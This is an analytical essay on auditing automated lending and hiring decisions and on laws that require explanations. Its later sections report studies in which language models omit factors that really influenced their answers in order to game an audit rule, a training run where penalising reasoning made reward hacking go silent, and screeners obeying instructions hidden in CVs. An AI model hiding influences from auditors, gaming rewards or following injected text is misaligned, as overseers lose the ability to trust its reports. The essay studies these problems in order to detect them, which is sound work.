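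A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller found that enforcement was also weak. The city department responsible relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. It had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The Comptroller's staff checked whether companies had published what the law required and found possible violations that the responsible department had missed. This is useful evidence of what non-specialists can do. The narrow duty made the check feasible, but it couldn't make up for the law's vague scope and an enforcer that waited for complaints. A duty to give faithful explanations would face the same two problems, and it would also require someone to judge whether each explanation is faithful, which nobody can do by dividing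 one number by another.

The audits also can't replace explanations for the people affected. Stewart (2026) points out in *Beyond Explanation* that an applicant can't use a finding about average disparities to contest a personal rejection. A tool could have an impact ratio of 1 and still reject one candidate because of a data error.

### Access to evidence in 168 legal cases

To find out what helps people who challenge automated decisions, Stewart collected 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025, from 19 countries, on matters such as jobs, credit, housing, welfare benefits and criminal sentencing. For each case, Stewart recorded how good the organisation's explanation was, how much evidence about the system the challengers obtained, and who won. Stewart counted a settlement of at least $50,000 or a formal finding by a regulator as a win.

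| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Still running | Success rate in resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

All six losses with full access were cases against online platforms. Stewart attributes these losses to Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The one win without access came through politics, when California reversed a mass lockout of benefit claimants after a public outcry.

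The quality of the explanation made almost no difference to whether challengers won. Among challengers who had evidence, 94% won both when the organisation had given a detailed explanation and when it had given none. The four challengers who received detailed explanations but had no evidence all lost.

Stewart warns, with good reason, that the study can't show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. Defendants who expect damaging disclosures often settle. Government agencies and well-funded public interest groups had access in all 85 of their resolved cases, and they would probably win more often than a person with a solo lawyer for other reasons too.

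The way Stewart classified borderline cases may also exaggerate the contrast. Stewart counted a case as partial access if the challengers could make a specific claim, such as that a system penalised applicants over 50, and as no access if they could say only that the system was biased. Challengers with a specific claim are more likely to win, so part of the gap may come from the definition. Stewart also coded all the cases alone, and the number of resolved cases without access is 11 in one table and 13 in another. With so few such cases, the 9% is a rough figure.

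Stewart recorded how detailed each explanation was but not whether it was true, so the results don't show that faithful explanations are useless in court. They fit a simpler account, that a challenger who can't check an explanation can't do much with it, whether or not it is true.

Two of the cases illustrate the difference evidence can make. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant objected to the use of a secret risk score in sentencing. He could not verify the score or compare it with similar defendants' scores, and the state's supreme court allowed its use. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a case in which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) alleged that its hiring software automatically rejected older applicants. Stewart credits that outcome to patterns across many applications.

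According to the EEOC's complaint, the first clue came from one applicant. After the company rejected her, she applied again with the same details but a more recent date of birth, and it offered her an interview. She had run a counterfactual test without seeing the model or receiving an explanation.

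## What explanation requirements reward

What companies write in their explanations depends partly on what they expect an auditor to check. For example, a lender whose auditor only checks that each refused applicant got a notice has a reason to send notices but little reason to make them accurate. If the auditor tests only the reasons in the notice, the lender has a reason to be careful about which ones it names.

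### Developers writing to a policy

In *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Omar and colleagues, 2025), 194 graduate students wrote explanations for a hypothetical device that screens people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The device rates severity from 0 to 4 using an image of the eye and the patient's age and gender. The students received a trained model and some data, and had about eight hours of work to write general documentation and explanations of individual results. Before the task, they had four hours of teaching on explanation and transparency. Most also had some internship, research or work experience in data science.

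In the first experiment, 124 students each received one of six policies. The short policies contained a single sentence from the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and the long ones added a detailed list of requirements. The stated purpose was either to help people work with AI or to preserve their dignity, and some policies gave no purpose. Students assessed their own compliance, and their grades didn't depend on it.

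The wording of the policy hardly affected what students wrote, which was mostly about things they already knew how to measure. They tended to report the model's accuracy even if their policy didn't ask for it, and rarely named the organisation responsible for the device, although the first sentence of every policy required it.

In the second experiment, held the following semester, all 70 students received the detailed list and were graded on compliance. Compliance rose for almost every requirement, but only 20% of students reported which personal data the device had used, and only 47% explained how to report misuse or harm.

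Grading did little to make the explanations understandable. Nahar and colleagues judged that about 88% of explanations required machine-learning expertise to understand. For explanations of individual results, the share was 87.7% without enforcement and 85.7% with it. Almost half of these explanations highlighted parts of the eye image with no description of what the highlighting meant. One student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers.

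In the first experiment, many students claimed to have met requirements they clearly hadn't, but many admitted that they didn't know how to write in plain language. *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations* (Tjaden, 2025) reports that 58% of the students with a short policy claimed their explanation served the policy's purpose, compared with 28% of those with a long one. Tjaden suggests that the purpose may have got lost among the detailed requirements. It may also be easier to claim compliance with a vague policy.

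An auditor should therefore check a company's self-assessment. Some of the checks are easy. For example, anyone with a list of the device's inputs can see that an explanation leaves out the patient's age and gender.

The comparison between the two experiments is imperfect because the second group also had clearer instructions about who would read the explanations. But the second policy left out the duty to name the responsible organisation, and compliance with that duty didn't rise, which suggests that grading caused the other improvements. The students had no access to nurses, patients or compliance staff. A manufacturer that faced fines and could hire such people might do better.

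Nahar and colleagues measured compliance and usefulness but not faithfulness, so they didn't test whether the highlighted parts of an image had influenced the model's rating. One of the explanations they praised told the patient what the scan showed, described the disease, and urged them to see a specialist. This is probably the information a patient needs most, but it doesn't explain how the model reached its result. A policy that rewards only usefulness could therefore produce useful explanations that give no reasons for the model's result that an auditor could test.

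### When audits make firms prefer opacity

Firms have more to lose than students, and can also change the algorithm they have to explain. *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022) presents an economic model of how a profit-maximising firm would respond to audits that are costly and sometimes miss violations. In the model, the firm's algorithm may cause harm, for example by discriminating, without the firm knowing.

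The firm chooses how explainable to make its algorithm, written x, and the probability p that the algorithm complies with the rules. It tries to minimise

cost = C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) × m × η(x) × F

C(x) is the cost of making the algorithm more or less explainable than it would naturally be. Ψ(x, p) is the cost of compliance, which falls as explainability rises because the firm can find its own mistakes more easily. The rest is the expected fine, which is the product of the probability of a violation (1 − p), the probability of an audit (m), the probability that an audit finds the violation (η), and the size of the fine (F). The regulator chooses m by weighing the expected harm against the cost of auditing.

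Explainability can therefore help the firm by making compliance cheaper, or hurt it by making violations easier for auditors to find. If auditors do equally well whether or not the algorithm is explainable, only the benefit remains, and audits always lead the firm to invest in explainability. If explainability helps auditors a lot and the firm only a little, the firm makes its algorithm harder to understand than it would have been without audits. Lambin and Raizonville call this *obfuscation*. Where it happens, they recommend considering a minimum standard of explainability, or even no audits.

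With simple formulas for the costs, they find an exact dividing line. If each unit of explainability raises the audit success rate by b, the firm invests in explainability when

b < η³ × K × F / 4

where η is the success rate at the natural level of explainability and K is the harm from a violation. The table uses the values from their illustration, K = 1 and F = 4. Its last column also sets the one remaining constant to 1.

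| Audit success rate | Firm invests if one unit of explainability adds less than | Probability of compliance at the natural level |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 percentage points | 7% |
| 50% | 12.5 percentage points | 33% |
| 80% | 51 percentage points | 56% |

The units are arbitrary, so the percentages don't predict how a real firm would behave, but the pattern is informative. Weak auditors get little compliance and give the firm a reason to choose opacity, even if explainability would help the auditors only slightly. In the extreme case, where auditors can't find any violations in the algorithm as it stands, the firm invests in neither explainability nor compliance.

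An auditor who can find discrimination only when a model is easy to read is in the worst position, because their success rate is low and depends heavily on explainability. An auditor who compares approval rates between groups, or changes one input and reruns the model, depends much less on explainability. By the logic of Lambin and Raizonville's model, a firm that expects these simpler tests has less to gain from opacity.

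Requiring firms to disclose how explainable their algorithms are can also backfire. If explainability doesn't affect audit success, disclosure always helps, because the regulator can infer that a firm with an explainable algorithm probably complies, and audit it less often. But if explainability makes audits much more successful, the regulator may concentrate on explainable firms, where it is more likely to find violations. If fines are also small and explainability does little to reduce compliance costs, firms invest less than they would without disclosure. An audit department that starts with the models it finds easiest to read could have the same effect. Lambin and Raizonville suggest that regulators credibly commit not to choose their targets this way.

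The model treats explainability as a real property of the algorithm that helps both the firm and the auditor. It leaves out an important alternative, in which a firm keeps an opaque algorithm and attaches a convincing but unfaithful explanation. This might cost the firm very little, and an auditor who judged explanations by how they read would accept the explanation. Lambin and Raizonville also don't test their model on data about real firms, so it is better evidence of the direction of incentives than of their strength.

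### Why naming a factor can be costly

Auditors with limited time may start by testing the reasons an explanation gives. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can reward explanations that leave factors out, even with a scoring method designed to reward honesty.

In a setup called a verification game, a language model answers a question and then rates how much each factor influenced its answer, from 0 to 1. An auditor replaces one factor at a time and checks whether the answer changes. A factor's true influence is the probability that replacing it changes the answer. The auditor estimates this probability from a few trials, and the model loses points equal to the squared difference between its rating and the estimate.

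Because the estimate comes from a small number of trials, even an accurate rating loses points on average:

expected penalty = (rating − influence)² + influence × (1 − influence) / trials

The second term is measurement noise. For an influence of 0.5 and three trials, it is 0.5 × 0.5 / 3, or about 0.083. The answer can change in zero, one, two or three of the trials, so the estimate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and an honest rating of 0.5 can't match it exactly.

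Suppose replacing an applicant's debts always changes a lending model's decision, while replacing the postcode changes it half the time. The auditor can check only one factor and picks it with probability proportional to the rating the model reports. If the model reports accurate ratings of 1 for debts and 0.5 for postcode, the auditor checks debts two-thirds of the time, with no penalty, and postcode one-third of the time, with an average penalty of 0.083. The overall expected penalty is about 0.028. If the model instead reports 0 for postcode, the auditor always checks debts and the penalty is zero.

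Running more trials reduces the penalty for honesty, but there is still no penalty for leaving out the postcode. Zhang and colleagues also considered a bonus for each reported factor that the auditor checks. This creates an incentive to report factors that had no influence. In their simulation, the best strategy was to give such factors ratings of around 0.39. In a refusal notice, this would mean adding irrelevant reasons.

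They solve this by choosing some of the checks without regard to the report. The next table shows the lending example with these *report-independent* checks split evenly between the two factors.

| Share of checks that are report-independent | Penalty for an honest report | Penalty for leaving out the postcode |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.028 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| 25% | 0.031 | 0.042 |
| 100% | 0.042 | 0.167 |

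Leaving out the postcode is now risky, because the auditor may check it anyway and find an influence that contradicts the report. In this example, honesty becomes the better choice once about 18% of checks are chosen independently of the report. With ten trials per check instead of three, about 6% is enough. The total number of checks stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues recommend making a small share of checks independent of the report, and they found good results with 10%. They simulated an agent that always chose the highest-scoring report, using measured influences from 4,000 answers by language models. When checks depended entirely on the report, the agent rated 63.1% of factors accurately and set the other 36.9% to zero. The accurately rated factors appear to be those that had no influence, since the agent inflated exactly 63.1% of factors when it could earn a bonus. It therefore seems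 to have denied every real influence. When 10% of checks were independent of the report, the agent rated about 98% of factors truthfully, and when all checks were independent, it rated all of them truthfully.

Making 10% of checks independent of the report may not be enough elsewhere. If replacing a factor always changes the answer, there is no measurement noise, so honesty and silence score equally and even a tiny share of these checks makes honesty score higher. Benchmarks with many such factors are therefore easy to fix. But if every factor has an influence of 0.5 and each check has three trials, Zhang and colleagues' formula requires a share above 25% before honesty scores higher than complete silence.

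They then tested five commercial language models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. Each model was asked to pick the report with the highest expected reward from a menu ranging from fully truthful to silent (all zeros). When the menu listed the rewards, the models overwhelmingly chose the silent report if checks depended on the report, and the truthful one if they didn't. This mostly shows that the models can find the largest number in a list. When given only a description of the audit rule, they chose the truthful report much less often.

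The researchers also had the models play repeated rounds with feedback on their scores. Report-dependent checks led to more suppression, as the theory predicts, and the effect was clearer for the two strongest models in games of 20 rounds. Zhang and colleagues treat these results as evidence of a tendency toward suppression rather than a settled strategy. The models they tested therefore didn't reliably exploit the audit rule unless someone had worked out the rewards for them, which a lender's lawyers and engineers could easily do.

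Models can also leave real influences out of their explanations without any incentive to do so. One question described a job interview in which Helen did badly on the maths questions and John did well, then asked who was good at maths. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered John and gave gender an importance of zero, although its answer changed when the researchers altered gender. An auditor who checked only the factors the model had named would have missed gender's influence. But the changed answer isn't clear evidence of bias, because the researchers' method swaps attributes between the two people. If the swap made Helen the successful candidate, a fair reader would change the answer too. An auditor should read the altered question before drawing a conclusion.

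An auditor who samples refusal notices and tests only the reasons they list is using a report-dependent rule. The incentive to leave out a factor may be much stronger for lenders than in the game, which penalises only inaccurate ratings. A lender that names the applicant's postcode as a reason risks a discrimination investigation, even if the notice is accurate.

### A training run that penalised written reasoning

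Training can produce the same kind of silence even when no one has worked out what they would gain from it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to a model's written reasoning. *Reward hacking* is when a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the detailed figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small existing training run that was not part of any production model.

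| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Characteristics of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking | Up by a relative 26% |
| Frequency of hacking-related terms | Down by a relative 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that happened silently | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% fall was in the use of certain words. Someone who monitored the run by counting those words would have reported a great improvement while signs of cheating in the solutions were increasing. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention more than tripled.

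Google also looked at a comparable run in which it had hidden the model's reasoning, so that the penalty could no longer act on that text. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. But this was only one small run, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a production model. Even after the decline, the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its reward hacks, so someone reading its reasoning could still have caught most of them.

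A lender could easily do the same thing deliberately. Suppose it adapts a language model to assess loan applications, and its reviewers mark down any reasoning that mentions the applicant's neighbourhood. The model might stop using the neighbourhood or only stop mentioning it, and an auditor couldn't tell which from the reasoning. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as a reason for Google's practice of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. An auditor can ask the lender whether it, or anyone who trained the model for it, rewarded or penalised the reasoning text, though the lender may not know how the original developer trained the model.

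Leaving the reasoning text alone may not be enough to keep it informative. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports OpenAI research on how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control their written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can increase that control, and so can training on text generated by other models. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

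Such control can also go unnoticed when a developer releases a model. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any other current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet. A lender that adopted the model then could not have given an auditor the benchmark result.

### The case for requiring reasons anyway

Requiring explanations can improve decisions even if no one can fully verify the explanations. A loan officer who has to state a reason may avoid a refusal that would be hard to justify, and preventing such refusals was one of the original aims of the US notice duty. Worrying that a colleague, a customer or a court might question the reason is enough to deter a person, even if they don't expect a sophisticated test.

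None of the research here measures how many bad decisions such duties prevent. That would be hard to do, because loan officers leave no record of the refusals they decided against. The discrimination at Citibank shows that the duty doesn't deter everyone, but it doesn't show how many people the duty did deter.

But in the same case, no employee would have needed to send the incriminating email asking a colleague for reasons if there had been no duty to give them. Such a duty can therefore help investigators even when it fails to prevent the offence, at least when people make the decisions.

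Requirements can also push firms to understand their own models, which is the strongest argument for them in Lambin and Raizonville's analysis. If a firm can see why its model refuses people, it can find and correct unlawful patterns before a regulator does. Lambin and Raizonville also conclude that firms subject to audits will generally invest less in explainability than would be best for society, provided that explainability helps auditors and that firms do not comply more than they should. That supports a minimum standard, but enforcing one would require defining and measuring explainability precisely enough.

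For example, US examiners directed car lenders to validate their reasons. The lenders may have used a convenient metric in their reports, but they at least had to examine a process they had been relying on without evidence.

Enforcement also produced some real improvements in Nahar and colleagues' second experiment. It made students' handbooks for nurses significantly more likely to cover how people would use the device, including its limitations and possible harms. Even students who were only trying to satisfy the grading rules had to think about these subjects to write about them. Enforcement was much less effective for plain language, which required a skill the students didn't have. Requirements therefore seem most likely to work when a firm can already comply and lacks only a reason to.

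The burden of proof also affects firms' incentives. In Lambin and Raizonville's model, the regulator must prove a violation. They suggest, without working it out formally, that firms would have a much stronger reason to invest in explainability if they had to prove their innocence. An opaque model would then hinder the firm's defence instead of the auditor's investigation. A non-specialist auditor could reject a file that contained no test of the stated reasons. But the lender would still choose which tests to show and could pick a faithfulness metric that favours its preferred reason, so the auditor or regulator would need to specify the tests in advance.

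An explanation requirement also shouldn't make honest lenders the most likely to be caught. If an auditor looks for discrimination only by searching notices and reasoning texts for forbidden reasons, only the lenders that admit to such reasons will face penalties. A lender that names the postcode should still have to answer for using it. But if the auditor also tests the postcode's effect at lenders that never mention it, leaving it out of the notice protects a lender much less.

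## Audit procedures that need less expertise

An auditor with no training in machine learning can find out whether a postcode affects a lender's decisions, provided someone can rerun the lender's model. Several other procedures replace reading an explanation with a check that a lawyer or accountant can run, or at least judge.

| Procedure | Skill the auditor needs | Access | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
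| Change one input and count the changed decisions | Sampling and counting | Query access | Stand-ins for the input, joint effects |
| Act on the stated reasons and see whether the decision changes | Careful reading | Query access or the written rules | Reasons that the notice leaves out |
| Compare a stated assessment with the person's file | Knowledge of the job or product | Files and records | Hidden reasons that fit the file |
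| Require a standard faithfulness score | Checking a test report against a standard | The company's test report | Explanations tuned to the score |
| Recalculate the decision of a simple model | Arithmetic | The full scoring table | Forbidden grounds behind permitted inputs |
| Have an AI assistant run the tests | Preparing cases with known answers | Whatever the tests need | Errors unlike those in the prepared cases |

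### Changing the postcode in 300 files

Suppose a lender says that postcode plays no part in its decisions. The auditor draws 300 past applications at random, has someone change only the postcode in each file, and runs the altered files through the model. The auditor then counts how many decisions differ from the originals.

If changing the postcode in a sample of 300 loan files changes no decisions, the postcode might still affect a few applicants who weren't in the sample. But if it changed 1% of all decisions, the chance of seeing no change in 300 files would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A quick way to estimate this limit is to divide 3 by the number of files, here 3/300. For a lender with 50,000 applications a year, 1% is 500 people, so the audit report should state the limit instead of saying that postcode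 has no effect. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 files.

A single changed decision contradicts the lender's claim. If six decisions change, the estimated rate is 2%. Zhang and colleagues' formula for the variance of such a rate, rate × (1 − rate) / number of runs, gives a range of roughly 0.4% to 3.6% for the true rate.

This assumes that the model always gives the same answer for the same file, which a language model may not do. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four language models as screeners of job applications and ran each CV 20 times to allow for such variation. An auditor of a similar system should also rerun some unaltered files to see how often the decision changes even though the file hasn't.

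The auditor should choose the replacement postcodes, because swapping one wealthy suburb for another tests very little. Zhang and colleagues recommend replacements that differ enough to change the answer if the input matters, but still fit the rest of the file. Someone who knows the area will probably choose them better than a programmer.

The result also depends on how many of the 300 applicants were near the cutoff. If only 15 were close enough for a postcode to change the decision, finding no changes among them puts the upper limit on the rate of changed decisions for such applicants at 18%, not 1%. The auditor can draw an extra sample from applicants who narrowly passed or failed, or ask for scores as well as decisions. In one of Roy and colleagues' examples, the model MiniMax-M3 lowered a software engineer's average score from 72.0 to 59.5 after the researchers removed three required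 qualifications from the CV. When asked only for a yes or no, it shortlisted every version, so a count of changed decisions would have suggested that the qualifications didn't matter.

Comparing only group averages can hide effects too, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Roy and colleagues put different Indian surnames on identical CVs and found no significant difference between caste groups. Yet GPT-OSS-120B scored one CV 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers picked out such pairs after seeing the results, so chance may explain the differences.

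### What a clean result leaves open

A model that does not use the postcode can still use stand-ins such as the location of the applicant's bank branch, so the auditor should ask for every input that reveals the neighbourhood to be changed together. Roy and colleagues similarly point out that removing the name from a CV may not hide a person's group, because other details can still reveal it.

A non-specialist auditor using common sense will find only the obvious stand-ins for postcode. A model might infer the neighbourhood from a pattern of card payments that no reader would recognise. Finding that pattern takes a specialist, who can test how well the other inputs predict the postcode. The non-specialist can still compare approval rates between neighbourhoods. A large gap after a clean postcode test doesn't prove that the model uses a stand-in, but the lender should have to explain it.

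Some changes to an applicant's features alter a decision only in combination. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes a rejected job applicant who would still have been rejected if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but not if she had been a white man. This can happen in a very simple model. If an applicant misses the cutoff by 5 points and each change adds 3, she passes only with both changes.

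Changing one input at a time, as Zhang and colleagues did, misses effects that appear only when several inputs change together. But the number of combinations grows quickly, from 7 for three suspect inputs to 1,023 for ten. An auditor with legal training can't test them all, but can use discrimination law and past complaints to choose the most suspicious ones.

The lender may also have tested a different model from the one it uses. Roy and colleagues treat their results as valid only for a particular configuration, because changing the model, the prompt, the screening rules or users' permissions can alter how the system behaves. An auditor can check for a mismatch by running the 300 unaltered files through the tested model and comparing its answers with the recorded decisions. If they all match, the same 3/300 rule implies that the tested model probably disagrees with the recorded decisions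 in fewer than 1% of cases.

A dishonest lender could pass that check by looking up the old decisions and returning them for the altered files. The auditor can catch this by mixing in files that ought to produce a different answer, such as approved applications with the income cut to zero. If those come back approved, the lender didn't run the model on them. A lender that substituted answers more carefully would be hard to detect from yes-or-no answers, so it is better for the auditor to watch the live system process the files. Even an honest test of 300 files will almost certainly miss behaviour that affects one applicant in 10,000.

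### Acting on the stated reasons

Arunkumar tests whether an explanation would help someone who acted on it, whereas the postcode test doesn't use the explanation. An explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while the request stays the same. The request has to stay the same because otherwise a student refused one kind of grant could count as succeeding by applying for another.

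For the applicant refused a loan over delinquency and inquiries, correcting both stated reasons would lower the score by 5.5 points. If approval required a drop of 3.5 points, the notice would pass this test even though it omits utilization, and correcting that alone would have been enough. If approval required a drop of 6 points, the notice would fail even though both stated reasons are true.

An auditor needs only to read the notice, make the changes and rerun the model. Where written rules determine the outcome, as with many public benefits, the auditor may be able to work out the answer without a computer. The auditor should also check how many facts the explanation cites, because an explanation that lists everything the person could change will pass whenever any change could help.

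Arunkumar scored 141,750 explanations by 20 language models, covering rules on public benefits and on access to computer systems. In six of the seven rule systems, at least 95% of refusals with more than one independent reason could not be reversed by resolving any single true reason. On refusals with several reasons, explanations from the strongest commercial models passed 92% to 99% of the time, and those from small open models 23% to 70%. With four or more independent reasons, the commercial models averaged 84%. Instructing the model to name every rule that caused the refusal takes no technical skill, and it raised the pass rate of all 14 open models that had started below 90%.

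In a stricter version of the audit, the auditor follows the advice literally instead of looking for any change that works. When 13 models wrote explanations for the person who made the request, their advice worked as written in only 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. Auditors should prefer this version because a family applying for housing will do what the letter suggests and can't search for combinations that happen to work.

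These results come from simplified rules and invented applicants, so they don't show how often real agencies mislead people. For credit decisions, the auditor also needs to know how often any explanation could pass. In an experiment in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024), 41.0% of people refused credit could reverse the decision by changing one feature, 36.8% could reverse it only by changing two or more at once, and 22.2% could not reverse it. No honest notice to that last group would pass, so a failure doesn't prove that the stated reason is false.

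A pass also doesn't prove that the stated reason drove the refusal. A lender that marks down applicants from one neighbourhood could cite low income, and a high enough income might well have got the applicant approved despite the penalty.

### Comparing an assessment with the CV

Some checks don't require running the model. If an automated screener reports that a candidate lacks database experience, anyone who knows the job can check that against the CV.

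Roy and colleagues tested this kind of consistency on 210 invented CVs for 14 jobs. They started with CVs that met every requirement, then removed evidence of required qualifications or added evidence of preferred ones. They then asked the four models to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear. All four reliably detected the additions, but the share of removals they detected ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A recruiter could have found the same errors by reading the CVs.

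The researchers also tried to manipulate the models. In one test, a user without the authority to change the rules asked them to drop a mandatory requirement. When the models had no instructions about who held that authority, they complied about 65% of the time. Of the attacks that the researchers analysed for consistency, 93 reversed the decision, and in all 93 the stated justification gained a new fault, such as marking a missing qualification as met. When the decision stayed the same, new faults appeared in only 8 of 2,098 cases. Someone who compared the decision and its reasons with the CV would therefore have had a fault to find in every reversal.

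Roy and colleagues call this property fidelity, but they mean only that the assessment is consistent with the CV, the screening rules and users' permissions. They state that their audit doesn't establish whether an explanation represents the model's internal computation. This narrow aim makes the procedure usable by non-specialists, but it also means the procedure doesn't test faithfulness. For example, a model that marks a candidate down for her age can still accurately list the qualifications she lacks.

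The study also recommends that companies record whether a candidate met a requirement or had it waived, since both can lead to the same shortlist. An auditor can easily check whether a company does this. The study didn't test whether such records help human reviewers find more errors.

### A standard score

A regulator could reduce the skill auditors need by choosing a faithfulness metric and a pass mark for everyone. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) argues for standard metrics partly because auditors have nothing to measure an explanation against, so any explanation is acceptable. Its authors, Seth and Sankarapu, want a common core of metrics, with additions for fields such as health and finance. They don't propose pass marks, so a regulator would still have to set them.

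The main objection is that companies will aim for the score instead of for faithful explanations. Seth and Sankarapu describe several ways to do this, including adjusting the evaluation's settings until the result looks good and optimising explanations for the metric without making them reflect the model. A pass mark makes the problem worse, because a lender just below it gains a lot from tuning, while one above it gains nothing from making its explanations more accurate. In the refusal based on three flags, a lender could meet a pass mark of 0.50 on comprehensiveness and still leave the postcode out of the notice.

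*Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which presents a method for testing language models for unfairness, warns that companies might audit only the metrics on which they perform well.

Seth and Sankarapu propose developing metrics that can't be manipulated through their settings. This is a worthwhile research goal, but current metrics all depend on choices such as the comparison group. For now, it would be more realistic for the regulator to fix those settings and for the auditor to draw the test files after the lender has committed to an explanation method. This would prevent the lender from tuning its explanations to the test files, though it could still tune them to the metric's formula.

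A standard score would be more useful for finding bad explanations than for approving good ones. Every lender has a reason to raise its score, so a low score probably indicates a real problem, while a high score may only mean that the lender tailored its explanations to the scoring formula.

### Models simple enough to recalculate

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that always matched an opaque model could replace the model, and any other explanation is wrong in some cases. A readable model needs no separate explanation that could be unfaithful.

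Consider a lender that approves anyone with at least 50 points on this scorecard:

| Factor | Better result | Worse result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment record | Clean: 30 | Late payment: 5 |
| Credit in use | Little: 25 | Most of it: 10 |
| Credit history | Long: 20 | Short: 5 |

An applicant with a late payment, little credit in use and a short history gets 5 + 25 + 5 = 35 points. Having no late payment would have added 25 points and a longer history would have added 15, and either would have been enough for approval. An auditor can redo this calculation by hand for 50 refusals. Any mismatch means the lender made a mistake or used something that isn't on the card.

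The usual objection to simple models is that they predict less well, which Seth and Sankarapu describe as the trade-off. Rudin disputes that this is a general rule, especially for data that already come in meaningful columns, as loan files do. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) give Rudin some indirect support in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They point out that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, so a company can choose among them for other reasons, such as fairness or readability. But the equally good models may not include a readable one.

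Górski cites research finding that banks tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough, and reports the same from experience. The loss of accuracy therefore seems tolerable in much of consumer credit, though this evidence doesn't show how large it is. A lender can measure the loss for its own customers by fitting a scorecard to the same data as the more complex model and comparing their error rates. An auditor can demand that comparison without being able to build either model.

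The practical criterion is whether the auditor can recalculate a decision, not whether the model is labeled "interpretable." Seth and Sankarapu warn that researchers later found many supposedly interpretable designs did not provide faithful explanations, and Górski notes that even readable models usually take some skill to understand. Most accountants could not work through a scorecard with 300 mathematically transformed inputs. Even a model that meets the criterion can discriminate, for example by giving points for an address, but the auditor will see those points on the scorecard.

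A scorecard can't process the text of a CV or a letter, but a company can have a language model fill in a checklist of qualifications and then apply a fixed, written rule to the answers. Roy and colleagues see this as a way to make individual judgments checkable. The language model, which is the opaque part of the system, then produces only statements about the CV, which a recruiter can verify. One of Roy and colleagues' models detected just 26% of the removed qualifications, so someone would have to verify these statements regularly.

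### AI assistants that run the tests

An auditor who can't write code could have an AI assistant alter the 300 files, run them and count the changes, but would then have to know whether the assistant did the work properly. Tools for this kind of work are already appearing. *Audit Me If You Can* is meant to make fairness tests accessible to groups with few resources, such as journalists and civil society organisations.

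An auditor who uses a language model to judge explanations has to choose both the question and the model carefully. In Arunkumar's study, three language models approved nearly all the explanations when asked whether the reasons were correct. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, Gemma-4-31B scored 0.92 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.67, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

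Arunkumar knew that Qwen3.8-27B was much less reliable than the others because an exact calculation was available for every case. Nobody could have seen this from the ratings alone.

Auditors can create a similar check by preparing cases whose answers they already know. For example, an auditor could give the assistant a mix of 25 notices whose advice failed when someone reran the model and 25 whose advice worked. If the assistant catches all 25 failures, its miss rate for notices like these is probably below about 11%. It might still miss other kinds of failure.

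Having the assistant run tests is safer than asking for its opinion, because an auditor can check the tests. If a test is meant to change only the postcode in each file, the auditor can open ten altered files, confirm that nothing else changed, and have someone rerun them. The auditor has no comparable way to check the assistant's view that an explanation seems sound.

Companies could also try to influence an assistant that reads their documents. When Roy and colleagues hid instructions in CVs, three of the four models often followed them if given no protection. Warnings and special formatting helped, but one model still followed the instructions with both in place. A lender's file could contain a sentence telling any AI reader to report no problems, so the auditor should give the assistant free text only when the test requires it.

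### Justification or evidence instead of explanation

An explanation's faithfulness is hard to verify, so auditors might do better to check something else, such as the legal justification that Górski wants lenders to give consumers. A lawyer can judge its facts, rules and argument from the file, without accessing the model or choosing a metric.

The best argument for this proposal is that it tests whether the facts and rules support the refusal, which is what matters most to the applicant. How a computer arrived at a justified refusal hardly matters, and the lender should reverse an unjustified one even if its SHAP chart is perfectly faithful. Górski compares a bank that uses an outside credit score to a court that hears an expert witness. A Polish judge isn't bound by the expert's opinion and can't justify a judgment merely by saying that an expert has decided. European data protection guidelines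 already move in this direction by calling for an explanation of which data a company used, why those data were relevant and how they affected the decision.

Górski also suggests that language models could write such justifications, with a layer of logical rules to limit their errors. Justifications would then take little effort to write, but it would also be easy to produce a persuasive one for almost any decision.

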